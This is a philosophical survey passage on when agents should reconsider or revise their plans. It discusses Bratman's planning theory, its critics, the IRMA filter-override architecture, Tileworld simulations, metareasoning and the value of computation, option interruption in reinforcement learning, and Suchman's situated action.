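The discussion so far is limited to people who abandon intentions only by reconsidering them. Bratman assumed this for simplicity in his 1987 book, but admitted in a note that it isn't always true. In an earthquake, he might drop his intention to play bridge that night without reconsidering it.

Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that this exception is too common to leave in a note. Smaller disruptions of this kind are common in travel, business and politics, and he thinks Bratman's account can't explain how people remain effective planners in such unstable surroundings. He proposes a further norm, plasticity, which is a readiness to modify a plan in response to new information about its environment. Plastic planners deliberately leave the means underdetermined and keep substitutes in mind.

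One of his examples is a man who plans a holiday in Japan as part of a larger plan to see Asia. A tsunami floods the area he meant to visit, so he starts planning a trip to Singapore. Another is Mark, a businessman who prepares his company for a merger and never considers an alternative. He reorganises the administration and pays for advertising, but the other company pulls out for a better offer, leaving Mark's company with huge losses.

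Bratman's theory seems able to handle both examples. The traveller changes a lower part of his plan and keeps a higher one, as the law student did, and it is hard to see how he could settle on Singapore without reconsidering where to go. Mark, too, has to reconsider once he believes that the merger is off. His mistake came earlier, when he committed more to the merger than he needed to. Makowski is right that good planners try to avoid this, and Bratman says less about it. Plasticity is useful advice about how much to settle in advance, but these examples don't show people revising plans without reconsideration.

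Makowski also complains that Bratman makes stability depend too much on the agent's psychology and too little on her surroundings. Bratman did discuss surroundings in 1987, when he described someone whose sensitivity to environmental hazards makes him likely to reconsider a trip to the library when he hears of a smog alert. The two-tier account can also allow for surroundings, because a habit's results depend on where the agent uses it. If rethinking the menu were worthwhile on eight of the ten evenings instead of three, the cook would gain 160 units and lose 60 by always rethinking, which would make it a much better habit than never rethinking.

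The earthquake case is harder to fit into this view. A bridge player who runs into the street hasn't judged that something else would be a better use of his evening, and his habits of reconsideration may have played no part. A full description of how people stop executing plans would have to cover his case, though explaining why he ran may not require a theory of rational planning.

### Governing oneself over time

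Bratman later came to think that the usefulness of planning gives people a reason to be planning agents in general, but can't fully explain why the norms of planning have force in a particular case (*Rational Planning Agency*, 2017). This is close to Smart's worry. He proposes that the norms get further support from their connection to self-governance, both at a single time and over time.

An agent who governs herself at a given time must act from a standpoint coherent enough to count as where she stands. Governing herself over time also requires her choices to be connected like the stages of a planned activity. Bratman compares this to people acting together. Each generation of builders working on a cathedral fits its part to what the others have done or will do, although the later builders can't influence the earlier ones. Similarly, the cook decides on a menu at four and expects to follow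 it at six, and at six she fits what she does to that decision.

Bratman applies this to a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. He can't rank the two. Suppose he decides to stay and later changes his mind, though he still can't rank them. He acts on something he values each time, so he governs himself at each moment. But switching breaks the connection between his earlier and later decisions, which makes him less self-governing over time. This is true even if he has had a more general plan throughout, such as giving due regard to duties of loyalty.

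If keeping the end were all that mattered, the cook could switch between risotto and gnocchi all evening and lose only time. On Bratman's later account, switching back and forth for no reason is a small loss in itself, a point the hierarchy of plans left out. So it matters why she changes a subgoal. The law student who switches subjects because of new information can still be fully in charge of her studies.

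An agent who doesn't care about governing herself over time might ask why this should motivate her. Bratman answers that planning agents who govern themselves over time have such self-governance as one of their ends, perhaps without realising it. He needs this end to explain willpower. For example, someone resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that once she is there, more will seem a good idea. At the party, her resolution conflicts with her current judgement, and it isn't clear which of them reflects where she stands. If she also cares about self-governance over time, that can shift her standpoint back towards the resolution. It doesn't always do so, because other things may matter more to her.

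Millgram doubts that many people have such an end. He says that people seek out romances and thrillers about characters swept away by passion or events, and make choices, such as having children, that make it hard to plan. He also points to people who let others run their lives. A battalion commander acting on orders is irrational if he fails to plan coherently, and Millgram thinks the explanation should be the same as for anyone else.

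The commander is the harder case for Bratman, because he needs to settle on means in time whether or not he cares about governing himself. The original defence, that planning is useful for agents with limited time, easily covers him, but it leaves the gap that the appeal to self-governance was meant to fill. Millgram himself suggests avoiding the problem by treating coherence as a precondition for having a standpoint at all, rather than as a means to something the agent wants. Whichever defence is best, the dispute is about why people *should* plan coherently, and it does not affect the description of plans as partial and hierarchical.

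### When the policies go too

In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) also criticises the view's description of agents. He argues that people live in a series of niches, such as professions, each with its own standards and ways of deciding. Plans work well inside a niche because its main features are stable. But people sometimes have to leave a niche for reasons they could not have anticipated, and he thinks they then need another kind of rationality.

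Millgram's example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. He has policies of accepting his old supervisor's advice, ignoring outlandish rumours and keeping politics out of career decisions. When he loses his post, his supervisor advises him to wait for better times, and the reports of what is happening to other Jews sound like outlandish rumours. He should drop these policies and flee, but none of them would lead him to do so. If he does flee, Millgram says, Bratman's account can't show how the decision was fully his own, even though he is obviously thinking for himself.

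A defender might look for a more general policy that would have covered the emergency. Millgram replies that even if every situation has a policy that suits it, it doesn't follow that one policy suits them all. Stopping to look and listen is right in some emergencies and wrong in others, and people don't always recognise an emergency when they are in one. He concludes that an account of agency based on plans and policies can be "no more than half of the theory".

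Bratman offers his account as one model of self-governance and allows that there may be others, so the professor's case doesn't refute it. But the case shows a limit of the theory, which explains a change of means best when a larger plan stays in place, as the dinner does when the cook buys peas. Even when her guests cancel, she keeps nearly all her other plans and her usual ways of making decisions. The professor has to give up both his plans and the policies he would normally use to revise them.

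## The view that a second level of reasoning governs revision

Millgram's professor had policies for deciding when to change his plans, but none for deciding when to change those policies. Many AI researchers think that an agent needs a separate process for deciding when to reopen its plans, even during everyday tasks such as cooking. They call this metareasoning, or reasoning about whether, when and how to reason.

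Someone who holds this view can answer the argument from revision by saying that the cook executes one plan after another. The difficulty is describing the process that moves her from one plan to the next. It has to detect the empty crate and still leave her enough time to cook.

### An architecture with a filter

Bratman and colleagues designed such a process in 1988, in an architecture that later researchers call IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). The agent has four stores of information, which hold her beliefs, her desires, the recipes she knows and the plans she has adopted. Her practical reasoning then goes through these steps:

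1. A means-end reasoner looks for gaps in her plans and proposes ways to fill them. It can run at any time, but it must run if a plan is about to become incoherent for lack of means. If the cook hasn't chosen a vegetable, it might propose mushrooms and peas.
2. An opportunity analyser proposes options when she notices a change in her surroundings. These needn't be means to anything she already intends. The soup would come from here.
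3. A compatibility filter checks each option against her existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation. She normally ignores the others.
4. A filter override, which runs in parallel with the compatibility filter, contains a set of conditions under which she should consider an incompatible option after all. If an option meets one of them, she suspends the part of her plan that conflicts with it.
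5. In deliberation, she weighs the options that have got this far. The result is an intention, which she adds to her plans.

Suppose a friend invites the cook to a film at seven. Going would be incompatible with serving dinner at eight, and if none of her override conditions covers films, she declines without weighing the film against the dinner. If her sister rings from a hospital instead, that probably meets a condition, so she reconsiders whether to give the dinner. She may still decide to give it, because the override only leads her to weigh the new option against the dinner.

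The compatibility filter has to be quick too. Bratman and colleagues suggest it could rule out only options that overlap in time and place with something the agent already intends. For an important class of cases, a computer can check this in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also allow for "leaky" filters, which let through some options that conflict with the plan, and "clogged" filters, which block some that don't.

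### Why the override makes mistakes

The override exists to save the agent from deliberating, so it must take less effort than deliberation. If it took as much, she could deliberate about every option and do without it. Cariani points out that this also limits how accurate we can expect the override to be. If it let through exactly the options that deliberation would choose, she could adopt them without deliberating.

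Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie's first job is to fix a broken display. She assumes the picture tube has burnt out, so she brings a new one. Bratman and colleagues call her cautious if a new option leads her to reconsider and bold if she carries on without reconsidering.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
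|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, since this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, since repair is only slightly better and deciding took time |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, since she ends up with the same plan |
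| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers, but comparing them would keep her from important work | Carries on | Yes |

Bratman and colleagues don't count the last case against Rosie's design, even though she ends up using the worse tube.

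Bratman, Israel and Pollack don't think a designer can completely prevent an agent from wasting time on reconsideration or missing better options. If tubes are expensive, it makes sense for Rosie, the repair robot in their example, to reconsider whenever she finds an alternative to replacing one, though she will sometimes waste time on a tube that is too old to repair. If the designer makes her less ready to reconsider, she wastes less time but misses more cheap repairs. The right setting depends on what tubes cost, how much they differ and what else Rosie has to do.

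### Simulations in Tileworld

Bratman and colleagues left open which conditions should trigger the override. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, tested a version of the architecture in a simulated world. The agent moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is a group of cells, and the agent earns the hole's score by covering every cell with a tile. Filled holes disappear and new ones keep appearing, so the agent often has to choose between finishing its current hole and switching to another.

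The agent can simply choose the hole with the highest score. A more sophisticated version, as Cariani reports it, estimates a "likely value" for each hole:

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + 2·dist(h, t₁) + … + 2·dist(h, tₙ))

Here dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and t₁ to tₙ are the tiles needed to fill it. The distances to the tiles count double, presumably because the agent has to walk out to each tile and push it back.

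The override is simpler. It triggers if the new hole's score exceeds the current hole's score by more than a threshold, v. Suppose v = 1 and the agent is heading for hole A when two others appear.

| Hole | Score | Distance from agent | Distances to tiles | Likely value | Score minus A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 6 | 4 | 1 and 2 | 6/10 = 0.6 | |
| B | 8 | 10 | 5 | 8/20 = 0.4 | 2 |
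| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5/3 ≈ 1.7 | −1 |

Hole B triggers the override, but deliberation then favours A, so the agent has wasted its time. It never considers C, which is by far the best of the three. A threshold of −2 would let C through, along with B and many others. With a threshold of minus infinity, the agent would deliberate about everything.

The override makes these mistakes because it uses only scores, which the agent has without any effort. If it compared likely values instead, it would always get the right answer here, but it would then be doing all of the agent's deliberation. In a world this simple, that might be the best design. Cariani quotes Pollack and Ringuette's remark that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. He thinks ordinary planning often isn't that simple, and gives the examples of choosing when to change the subject of a conversation and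 working out how to finish a half-written script.

#### Reconsidering by the clock

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a variant of Tileworld to study agents that reconsider at fixed intervals. One agent reconsidered at every tick, another after a larger number of ticks, and a third only when it had finished with its current hole. Researchers usually call the last kind "bold", but Cariani prefers "stubborn", since boldness may suggest a readiness to change one's plans.

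According to Cariani, the stubborn agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time on deliberation that rarely produced anything new. When it changed very fast, the agents that reconsidered at every tick did best. The cook's best habit likewise depended on how often rethinking the menu would help.

These agents respond only to how much time has passed, not to what has changed. An agent that reconsiders every ten ticks may do so when nothing has happened and then miss a valuable hole that appears one tick later. Cariani expects a filter that responds to relevant changes to do better than any timetable. This seems likely if detecting those changes takes little computation, but a timetable may be better if it takes a lot.

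#### Comparing two estimates

Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons gave their Tileworld agent a way of weighing up whether to deliberate. In the simpler of the two designs that Cariani describes, the agent compares two numbers:

- q₁ is its distance in steps from the hole it intends to fill.
- q₂ is its average distance from the locations on the board, divided by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated.

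If q₂ is greater than q₁, the agent sticks to its intention; otherwise it deliberates again. Suppose the agent is 6 steps from its hole and its average distance from the locations on the board is 8. If one new hole has appeared, q₂ is 8, so the agent sticks to its intention. If two have appeared, q₂ is 4, so it deliberates again.

q₁ is meant to estimate how desirable the current intention is, and q₂ how desirable it is to deliberate again. Both are based on distances, though, so a lower number is better. The rule makes sense as a rough guess. An agent that has nearly reached its hole has little to gain from looking for another, and an agent near the middle of a board with many new holes probably has a good one nearby. But the rule ignores what the holes are worth and where the new ones are. The agent in the example would still carry on toward its current hole if a single very valuable one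 appeared right beside it.

### The value of computation

The general theory behind such comparisons treats thinking as one more action that the agent can choose. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked it out for agents that must decide at each moment whether to compute further or to act. The agent has a default action, which is what it would do if it stopped thinking now. The value of a computation c is then:

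VOC(c) = expected utility of the action chosen after c − expected utility of the default action − cost of the time c takes

The agent should carry out c only if this value is positive. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two reasons why a computation may not be worth doing. Either it takes more time than the gain justifies, or it can't change the agent's choice. For example, if the cook is sure to make risotto whatever she learns about gnocchi, learning about gnocchi has no value for her choice, even if it takes no time.

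The equation shows why one of the cook's habits worked better than the others. Rethinking the menu lost her 6 units each time and gained her 20 on three evenings out of ten, so on average it is worth 0.3 × 20 − 6 = 0 if she can't tell which evenings those are. But the news seems serious on three evenings out of ten, and rethinking gains her 20 on two of them. Rethinking is therefore worth about 13.3 − 6 = 7.3 units on an evening when the news seems serious, and about 2.9 − 6 = −3.1 on each of the other seven. If she knew these frequencies, she would rethink only when the news seemed serious, which is what the habit makes her do.

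To use the equation directly, the agent has to estimate what she would learn by thinking, which also takes time. If the cook would gain 7.3 units by rethinking but loses 8 units in working that out, she would have done better to follow the habit. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how an agent should divide its resources between solving a problem and reasoning about how to solve it. Horvitz reports in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* that it can be worth using some of these resources to decide how best to approach a problem. His program Protos monitored its own progress on a problem to find the best time to stop and act.

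In practice, agents have to simplify, often by evaluating each computation as if they would act immediately after it. This makes the estimate easier to compute, but it can lead an agent to stop thinking too early when two pieces of thinking are valuable only together. For example, the cook gains nothing by remembering a gnocchi recipe unless she also checks whether she has potatoes.

Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* combines Russell and Wefald's model with an agent that has beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent chooses its policy of reconsideration while it is running, to suit the current state of the environment. It can reconsider its intentions rarely when the environment is changing slowly and more often when it is changing quickly. A designer who followed Kinny and Georgeff's results would have to know the rate of change in advance.

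### Interrupting an option

Reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn from rewards how to act, has a version of this idea supported by a proof. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes an agent in a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the expected reward. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

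An *option* is a course of action that can last for many steps. It has three parts: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy for choosing actions while it lasts, and a condition for ending it. An option for opening a door might be available only where there is a door, direct the agent to reach for the knob and turn it, and end when the agent recognises that the door is open. Opening the door is a subgoal if the agent's goal is to get something on the other side.

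Suppose the agent has a policy for choosing between options, and knows how well it will do by following it. Let V(s) be the expected reward from state s if the agent chooses a new option there according to its policy. Let Q(h, o) be the expected reward from continuing option o after history h, which is everything that has happened since o began. If Q(h, o) is less than V(s), the agent expects to do better by dropping o than by finishing it.

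The interruption theorem is about an agent that drops options in at least some of these cases but otherwise chooses them exactly as before. Let V′(s) be its expected reward from state s. The theorem says that:

- V′(s) ≥ V(s) for every state s.
- V′(s) > V(s) if there is any chance that the agent, starting from s, will interrupt an option.

To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt only the option it is about to start, and must complete every later one. It behaves as before until it interrupts, when it exchanges Q(h, o) for the larger value V(s). Being free to interrupt this one option therefore can't make it worse off. The same reasoning applies to each later option in turn, so an agent that may always interrupt does at least as well as the original.

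#### A shorter walk

Suppose a walker receives a reward of −1 for every step. She walks 10 steps east to an oak tree, turns, and walks 10 steps north to her house. Each leg is an option, and she can start the second from anywhere within 11 steps of the house. The whole walk has a value of −20.

After 6 steps she comes within range of the house. If she continues to the oak, she has 4 steps left on this leg and 10 on the next, so Q = −14. If she chooses again, she will head straight for the house, which is √(4² + 10²) ≈ 10.8 steps away. Rounding up to 11 steps gives V = −11. She should therefore abandon the oak, which shortens the walk from 20 steps to 17.

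Sutton and colleagues give a larger example with seven landmarks, where each option takes the agent straight to one of them. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. Interrupting options cuts this to 474, compared with 425 for the best possible route. In another example, the agent has to move a mass from position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1, and another can take over once the mass is past 0.5. If the agent finishes the first option, the mass has to stop halfway and the trip takes over 200 steps. Switching early cuts this to 121.

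In all these cases, the agent drops a subgoal that it was right to adopt and could easily have reached. The walker was heading for the oak only because it was on the way home. Once she can go straight home, heading for the oak no longer helps.

#### What the theorem assumes

The values have to be correct. Suppose a fence between the walker and her house makes the short cut 16 steps long, but she still believes it takes 11. She will turn off before the oak and walk 22 steps in all, 2 more than if she had stuck to her plan. If her estimates also fluctuate from one step to the next, she may keep switching between the oak and the house.

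Switching and checking must also require no extra steps or computation. If changing course took the walker 4 extra steps, she would lose more than the 3 she saves. She would then need to interrupt only when V exceeds Q by more than the loss from switching, which amounts to a threshold like Pollack and Ringuette's. Sutton and colleagues say that checking typically takes far less computation than working out the values, and call interruption a "nearly free" improvement. That is plausible for an agent that already has the values, but less so for the cook, who has no stored number for every state her kitchen might be in.

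A friend waiting under the oak would be another reason not to change plans, which the reward of −1 per step leaves out. Bratman's argument that stability helps people coordinate is compatible with the theorem only if the designer includes the value of reliability in the rewards.

*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends interruption from rewards that lose value over time to agents that maximise their average reward per step. In the extreme case, an agent could reconsider at every step and never follow an option for more than one step at a time. Sutton and colleagues point out that options would still be useful to this agent, because they can make it much quicker to calculate what each situation is worth. Bratman would probably not call it a planning agent, since it would use plans for this calculation without being committed to carrying any of them out.

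### Whether these tests are metareasoning

Many researchers, including Schut and Wooldridge and van Zee and Icard, describe reconsidering intentions as metareasoning. Cariani doubts that the description explains much. In what he calls the inflationary sense, metareasoning requires a dedicated part of the mind for thinking about thinking. In the deflationary sense, any process that controls whether the agent reasons counts as metareasoning.

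Cariani applies this distinction to the agent that compares q₁ with q₂. The agent measures how far it is from some places, estimates how many holes have appeared, and then either deliberates or doesn't. He sees this as a basic test of the agent's surroundings, not as thinking about thinking. The test counts as metareasoning in the deflationary sense, but so does every act of reconsideration, including one that a loud noise sets off.

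He seems right about this agent. If the process that reopens a plan can be as simple as comparing two numbers, an agent can revise its plans sensibly without having a plan for revising them. The label fits Protos better, since Protos tracks how its own problem solving is going. The label also fits an agent that estimates the value of a computation from what it expects to learn.

#### What the agent can know cheaply

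Cariani wants a rule for the override that is precise, works for any task and takes almost no effort to apply. Pollack and Ringuette's comparison of scores is easy to apply, but he thinks it is too closely tied to one task. Suppose an agent has 95 points and needs to reach 100 as soon as possible. Filling a nearby hole worth 5 points would be enough, but a filter that compares scores will reject that option if the agent is already heading for a distant hole worth 10.

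The obvious generalisation is to compare how desirable the options are overall. But working out overall desirability is most of what deliberation does, so the override would no longer be cheap. Cariani's answer is to compare *known determinants* of desirability, which are factors that affect how much the agent wants an option and that it can know at little or no cost. Let dᵢ be one of these factors and τᵢ the threshold for it. An alternative triggers the override if, for at least one i:

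dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

The cook might care about preparation time, expense and how much her guests like a dish. If her threshold for time is 20 minutes and a neighbour offers her a lasagne that would save 40, she considers it without first having to decide whether it would make a better dinner.

Cariani suggests that an agent could keep a rough model of her own preferences alongside the preferences themselves. She would use the model only to decide when to think again, so her estimates needn't play any part in the deliberation itself. He takes the idea from explainable AI, where researchers use a second, simpler algorithm to give users an approximate account of what an opaque one is doing.

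His rule will sometimes let through options that aren't worth considering and block ones that are, as any quick test must. It would have the cook consider a dish that takes no time but tastes awful. It would also have her ignore one that is 15 minutes quicker, slightly cheaper and a little nicer than risotto, if none of these improvements passes its own threshold. A designer could lower the thresholds, but the cook would then spend more of the evening deliberating.

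Cariani also restricts the override to options that compete with something the agent has settled. Gnocchi compete with risotto as answers to the question of what to cook. A soup competes with a decision to cook a single course, but if the cook hasn't thought about the number of courses, the override doesn't apply to the soup, and Cariani leaves it to ordinary deliberation. In his formal version, however, ordinary deliberation covers only options that bring about something the agent's existing intentions need. The soup doesn't, so neither process seems to cover it. Bratman and colleagues' design handles this case better, because their opportunity analyser can propose the soup and the compatibility filter lets it through.

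Cariani ends by calling for simulations that compare his account with the alternatives. Until someone runs these simulations, the main support for his account is that it avoids the problems he finds in the alternatives.

### What revises the higher plan?

The view has a well-known difficulty if the second level consists of plans too. The cook's plan for the evening may need revising, so she has a plan for when to revise it. But that plan may also turn out badly, as the professor's policies did. If she needs another plan to revise that one, there is no obvious place to stop.

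Gilbert Ryle made a related argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that to act intelligently, a person must first consider what to do. Considering what to do can itself be done well or badly. If doing anything intelligently required an earlier act of intelligent consideration, that act would require a still earlier one, and nobody could begin. Ryle concluded that some intelligent behaviour doesn't come from prior thinking, and that a person can simply know how to do something, including how to think.

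The regress of revision is milder than Ryle's, in which the agent has to complete infinitely many acts before the first one. The cook needs a higher plan only if a lower one goes wrong, and two levels are usually enough. Even with three levels, she could be helpless if the third failed. The regress shows that, for any agent with a finite number of plans, something other than a further plan must determine how she uses or changes the highest one.

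#### Habits and fixed rules

The habits of reconsideration that Bratman describes are one way to end the regress. People can change these habits through experience or criticism from others, without a plan to change them.

For artificial agents, a designer can end it with a fixed rule, such as the threshold in Tileworld. Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, give a more elaborate example. Their agent has a number for how strongly it desires each goal. The number grows at every step at which the goal remains unsatisfied:

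new desire = old desire + 1 − degree of satisfaction

The agent's most strongly desired goals become its intentions. Current intentions take precedence over other goals, which prevents the agent from switching back and forth, but the agent drops an intention that is taking too long. In one example, an agent at the cinema intends to buy a snack after the film. Its desire to go home grows during the film, but it still intends to buy the snack. If someone steals its wallet, it gives up on the snack for now and heads home, while its desire for the snack keeps growing.

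An agent can also adjust such a rule. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agent who notices too much fruitless deliberation should raise the thresholds in her override, and one who notices too many missed opportunities should lower them. This adds a third level, with a fixed rule at the top. The first half of that rule is easier to follow than the second. If the cook spends half an hour rethinking the menu and keeps it as it was, she knows she has wasted the time. But she may never learn that she has missed an opportunity, because her filter kept her from thinking about it. She might therefore become more and more stubborn. To avoid this, she could occasionally consider an option that her filter would have blocked.

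#### Learned values

The walker who compares V with Q has no plan for when to drop an option. She compares two numbers, and she can improve the numbers by learning. Sutton and colleagues describe a rule for updating the estimated value of an option each time it ends. If the option ends at the agent's final goal, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (actual reward − old estimate)

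The number α determines how much one experience changes the walker's estimate. Let α be 1/4 and suppose that she doesn't know about the fence, so she values the short cut at −11 when its true value is −16. Her estimate falls to −12.25 after her first attempt, then to about −13.2, −13.9 and −14.4 after the next three. Going by way of the oak is worth −14, so after four attempts she stops taking the short cut. She has changed how she revises her plans without reasoning about it.

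The updating rule itself hasn't changed, however, and somebody had to choose α. If α is too small, she will keep arriving at the fence for weeks, but if it is too large, one unlucky walk can put her off a good route. A further process could adjust α, but it would have settings of its own, so learning still needs a fixed rule at a higher level.

#### One procedure that applies to itself

Another way to end the regress is to use the same procedure at every level. The AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar propose something like this in *P₂B*, a recursive acronym for "Plan to P₂B Better". They take planning to mean predicting the consequences of possible actions and taking those with good predicted consequences. A planner can also act to improve its own planning by collecting information, looking for faster methods, or putting itself in a position where it has better options.

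Kokotajlo and Kumar give the example of someone who looks up from her phone while walking through a building. She doesn't yet know where the door handle is, so she can't plan how to grasp it. Looking up lets her make a better plan a moment later. She doesn't need a separate plan for improving plans, because looking up is just another action with good predicted consequences. Similarly, a planner that finds its method of revision working badly can treat this as one more problem to solve. Kokotajlo and Kumar say this makes planning self-correcting.

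They acknowledge that their claim may look trivial because they define planning very broadly, to include both following a plan and following rules of thumb that have much the same results. They defend the definition as a useful framework for studying agency. That may be so, but the definition limits what the proposal can contribute here. If planning includes, by definition, carrying out a plan and any behaviour that resembles planning closely enough, then it is no discovery that agents who change their subgoals are still planning. The conditional plan had the same weakness when it included every possible change as a branch.

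One reader of the post raised a related problem. An agent could in principle have a complete table of the best action for every situation. It could not improve its planning, but it might still do things, such as keeping itself alive, that Kokotajlo and Kumar explain as planning to plan better. Another reader replied that under Kokotajlo and Kumar's definition, an agent that acts like a planner is a planner, so the agent with the table counts too. This reply is consistent, but it makes the definition even broader.

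A planner that always preferred to improve its planning would never get anything done. Kokotajlo and Kumar answer that a planner should also pursue its goal directly whenever there is an obvious way to, and that realistic planners can watch for such chances while they prepare. In a comment on the post, one of them adds that the best approach to almost any goal is to concentrate on better planning and think only occasionally about the goal itself.

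But someone or something has to decide how often "occasionally" is. If the planner checks at set intervals, it is following a fixed rule like the ones Kinny and Georgeff tested. If it works out each time whether more planning would be worthwhile, it has to estimate the value of computation, which is itself planning. The same procedure can make that estimate, so the planner doesn't need an endless supply of different plans. But running the procedure before every use of the procedure would lead to Ryle's regress, so at some point the planner has to start planning, or stop and act, without having planned to.

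## The view that plans are only one resource for action

Lucy Suchman holds that people normally act without having planned to, not only when planning has to stop somewhere. She wrote *Plans and Situated Actions* as a doctoral student in anthropology at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where colleagues were trying to build intelligent machines. The book is about situated action, which people work out moment by moment from their circumstances. A plan is one thing they can consult while they do this, and the vegetable crate is another. Suchman can therefore accept the conclusion of the argument from revision, that the cook who buys peas isn't executing a plan, though on her view the cook wasn't executing one on the way to the shop either.

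### Navigators and canoeists

Suchman begins with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two ways of crossing the open sea. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before responding. A navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk sets off with an objective but no course. He steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his route. Suchman claims that all situated action is essentially Trukese, "however planned or unplanned", so even the European with his chart has to respond to each wave as it comes.

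In the 1987 book that grew out of the report, she applied this to a canoeist who plans a route down some rapids. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, quote her as saying that once you have to handle the currents, you "effectively abandon the plan and fall back on whatever skills are available to you". They think experienced canoeists would find this very odd. In their view, a good plan gives a rough path, as broad as possible, that uses the main currents and avoids the obvious rocks. If the canoeist has to swerve, she deals with the obstacle and then makes returning to the path her subgoal. The plan's main benefit is that she faces fewer emergencies in which she has to improvise.

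Both descriptions could fit the same run. The canoeist didn't plan her paddle strokes, so she has to rely on skill for them. But if she passes to the left of the big rock because she decided to while still on the bank, the plan is still affecting her course halfway down. Vera and Simon note that Suchman, on the same page, allows that a plan may determine how the canoeist starts. Where she starts can affect much of the rest of the run.

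Suchman also thinks that people afterwards describe their actions as more orderly than they were, leaving out the improvising. The cook's account of her evening would therefore be poor evidence that she had followed a plan.

According to Suchman, people rarely think in terms of rules or steps while things go smoothly, and start to formulate procedures when something goes wrong. She borrows an example that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used to explain Martin Heidegger. A blind man walking with a cane notices the kerb rather than the cane, but he would notice the cane if it broke. If Suchman is right, the cook at the empty crate may be planning for the first time since she left home. A change of subgoal would then be one of the moments when planning matters most.

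### What the photocopier could detect

Suchman's own evidence comes from a large Xerox photocopier. Xerox advertised that users need only press the green start button, but customers complained that the machine was too complicated. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the second edition of Suchman's book, describes how she persuaded her colleagues to install one at the research centre and videotaped co-workers trying to use it. These co-workers were scientists and engineers, and they had trouble too. She concluded that people have to work to make sense of any unfamiliar machine, and that better instructions could never eliminate this work.

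Meanwhile, her colleagues were designing a computerised help system to act as an expert adviser on the copier. They followed the planning model then common in AI and encoded goals and plans in the program. Suchman studied people's exchanges with this system using sociologists' methods for analysing conversation. She found that the machine could detect only the user's actions that changed its own state. Someone standing beside the user might see her frown at an instruction or reach for the wrong tray, but the machine could register neither.

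The study is good evidence about using plans to interpret *other* people. A machine that has the plan for making copies, but little information about what the user is doing, often can't detect that she has misunderstood. The study is weaker evidence about whether people execute their own plans, because the cook doesn't have to infer what she is doing by observing herself. Suchman describes the study as "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry" into how people follow instructions, and not into how they use a copier in ordinary work. The users did need to interpret the instructions, but the instructions also affected what they did.

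### Programs and directions

Philip Agre and David Chapman turned Suchman's ideas into a proposal for AI. They contrast two views of how an agent uses a plan. On the first view, a plan is a program that a clever planner writes and a simple executive carries out mechanically. On the second, a plan is a communication, and using it is like following directions somebody has given you, which you have to interpret where you are.

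Agre and Chapman's example is the walk from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. Agre told three people who didn't know the area to go left out of the door and down to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, go left up the hill and take the first right. All three got there. He hadn't mentioned that Essex Street has no sign near that corner, that they would have to go round a fence, or that a driveway doesn't count as the first right. The walkers filled this in by looking around and using common sense. Agre and Chapman think people use their own plans in much the same way.

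They have four objections to treating plans as programs. One is that making such plans is intractable. It amounts to getting a computer to write programs, which raises questions that no procedure can decide in general. Chapman had proved discouraging results about AI planners, and the results got worse as the descriptions of actions became more realistic.

Unpredictable events are another difficulty. For instance, other people may change the world while the agent is acting. The planner can add a branch for each event it predicts, but if anything else happens, the executive can only stop the plan and return control to the planner.

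The plans would also need too much detail, because a mechanical executive needs instructions for everything, including things an agent on the spot could judge better. Grouping steps into stored subplans makes a plan shorter, but each subplan is very hard to write because it must work in all circumstances.

Finally, Agre and Chapman think that much of the effort of using a plan goes into working out how it applies at each point. A planner may prescribe PUT-ON(A, B), meaning "put block A on block B". It is easy to tell which blocks are A and B if every block has a bar code, but picking out your own suitcase at an airport takes work and may draw on almost anything you know.

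A library of methods can meet some of these objections, since a cook who has one doesn't have to invent a plan from scratch. But her method for buying mushrooms consists only of picking some out and paying. It doesn't specify which ones are fresh or which of two queues is for the till. She could store more methods for making these choices, but she would also have to apply each of those to whatever was in front of her.

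#### Missing the soup

Agre and Chapman also complain about planners that monitor execution and replan only when something fails. Suppose you work this way and are about to go through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. If the door is closed, you will find out when you reach it, but you can easily walk past a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen, because nothing has gone wrong. They compare this approach to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction".

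The soup in case (c) is like the pen on the desk. Every step of the risotto can go ahead, so nothing triggers the executive to call the planner.

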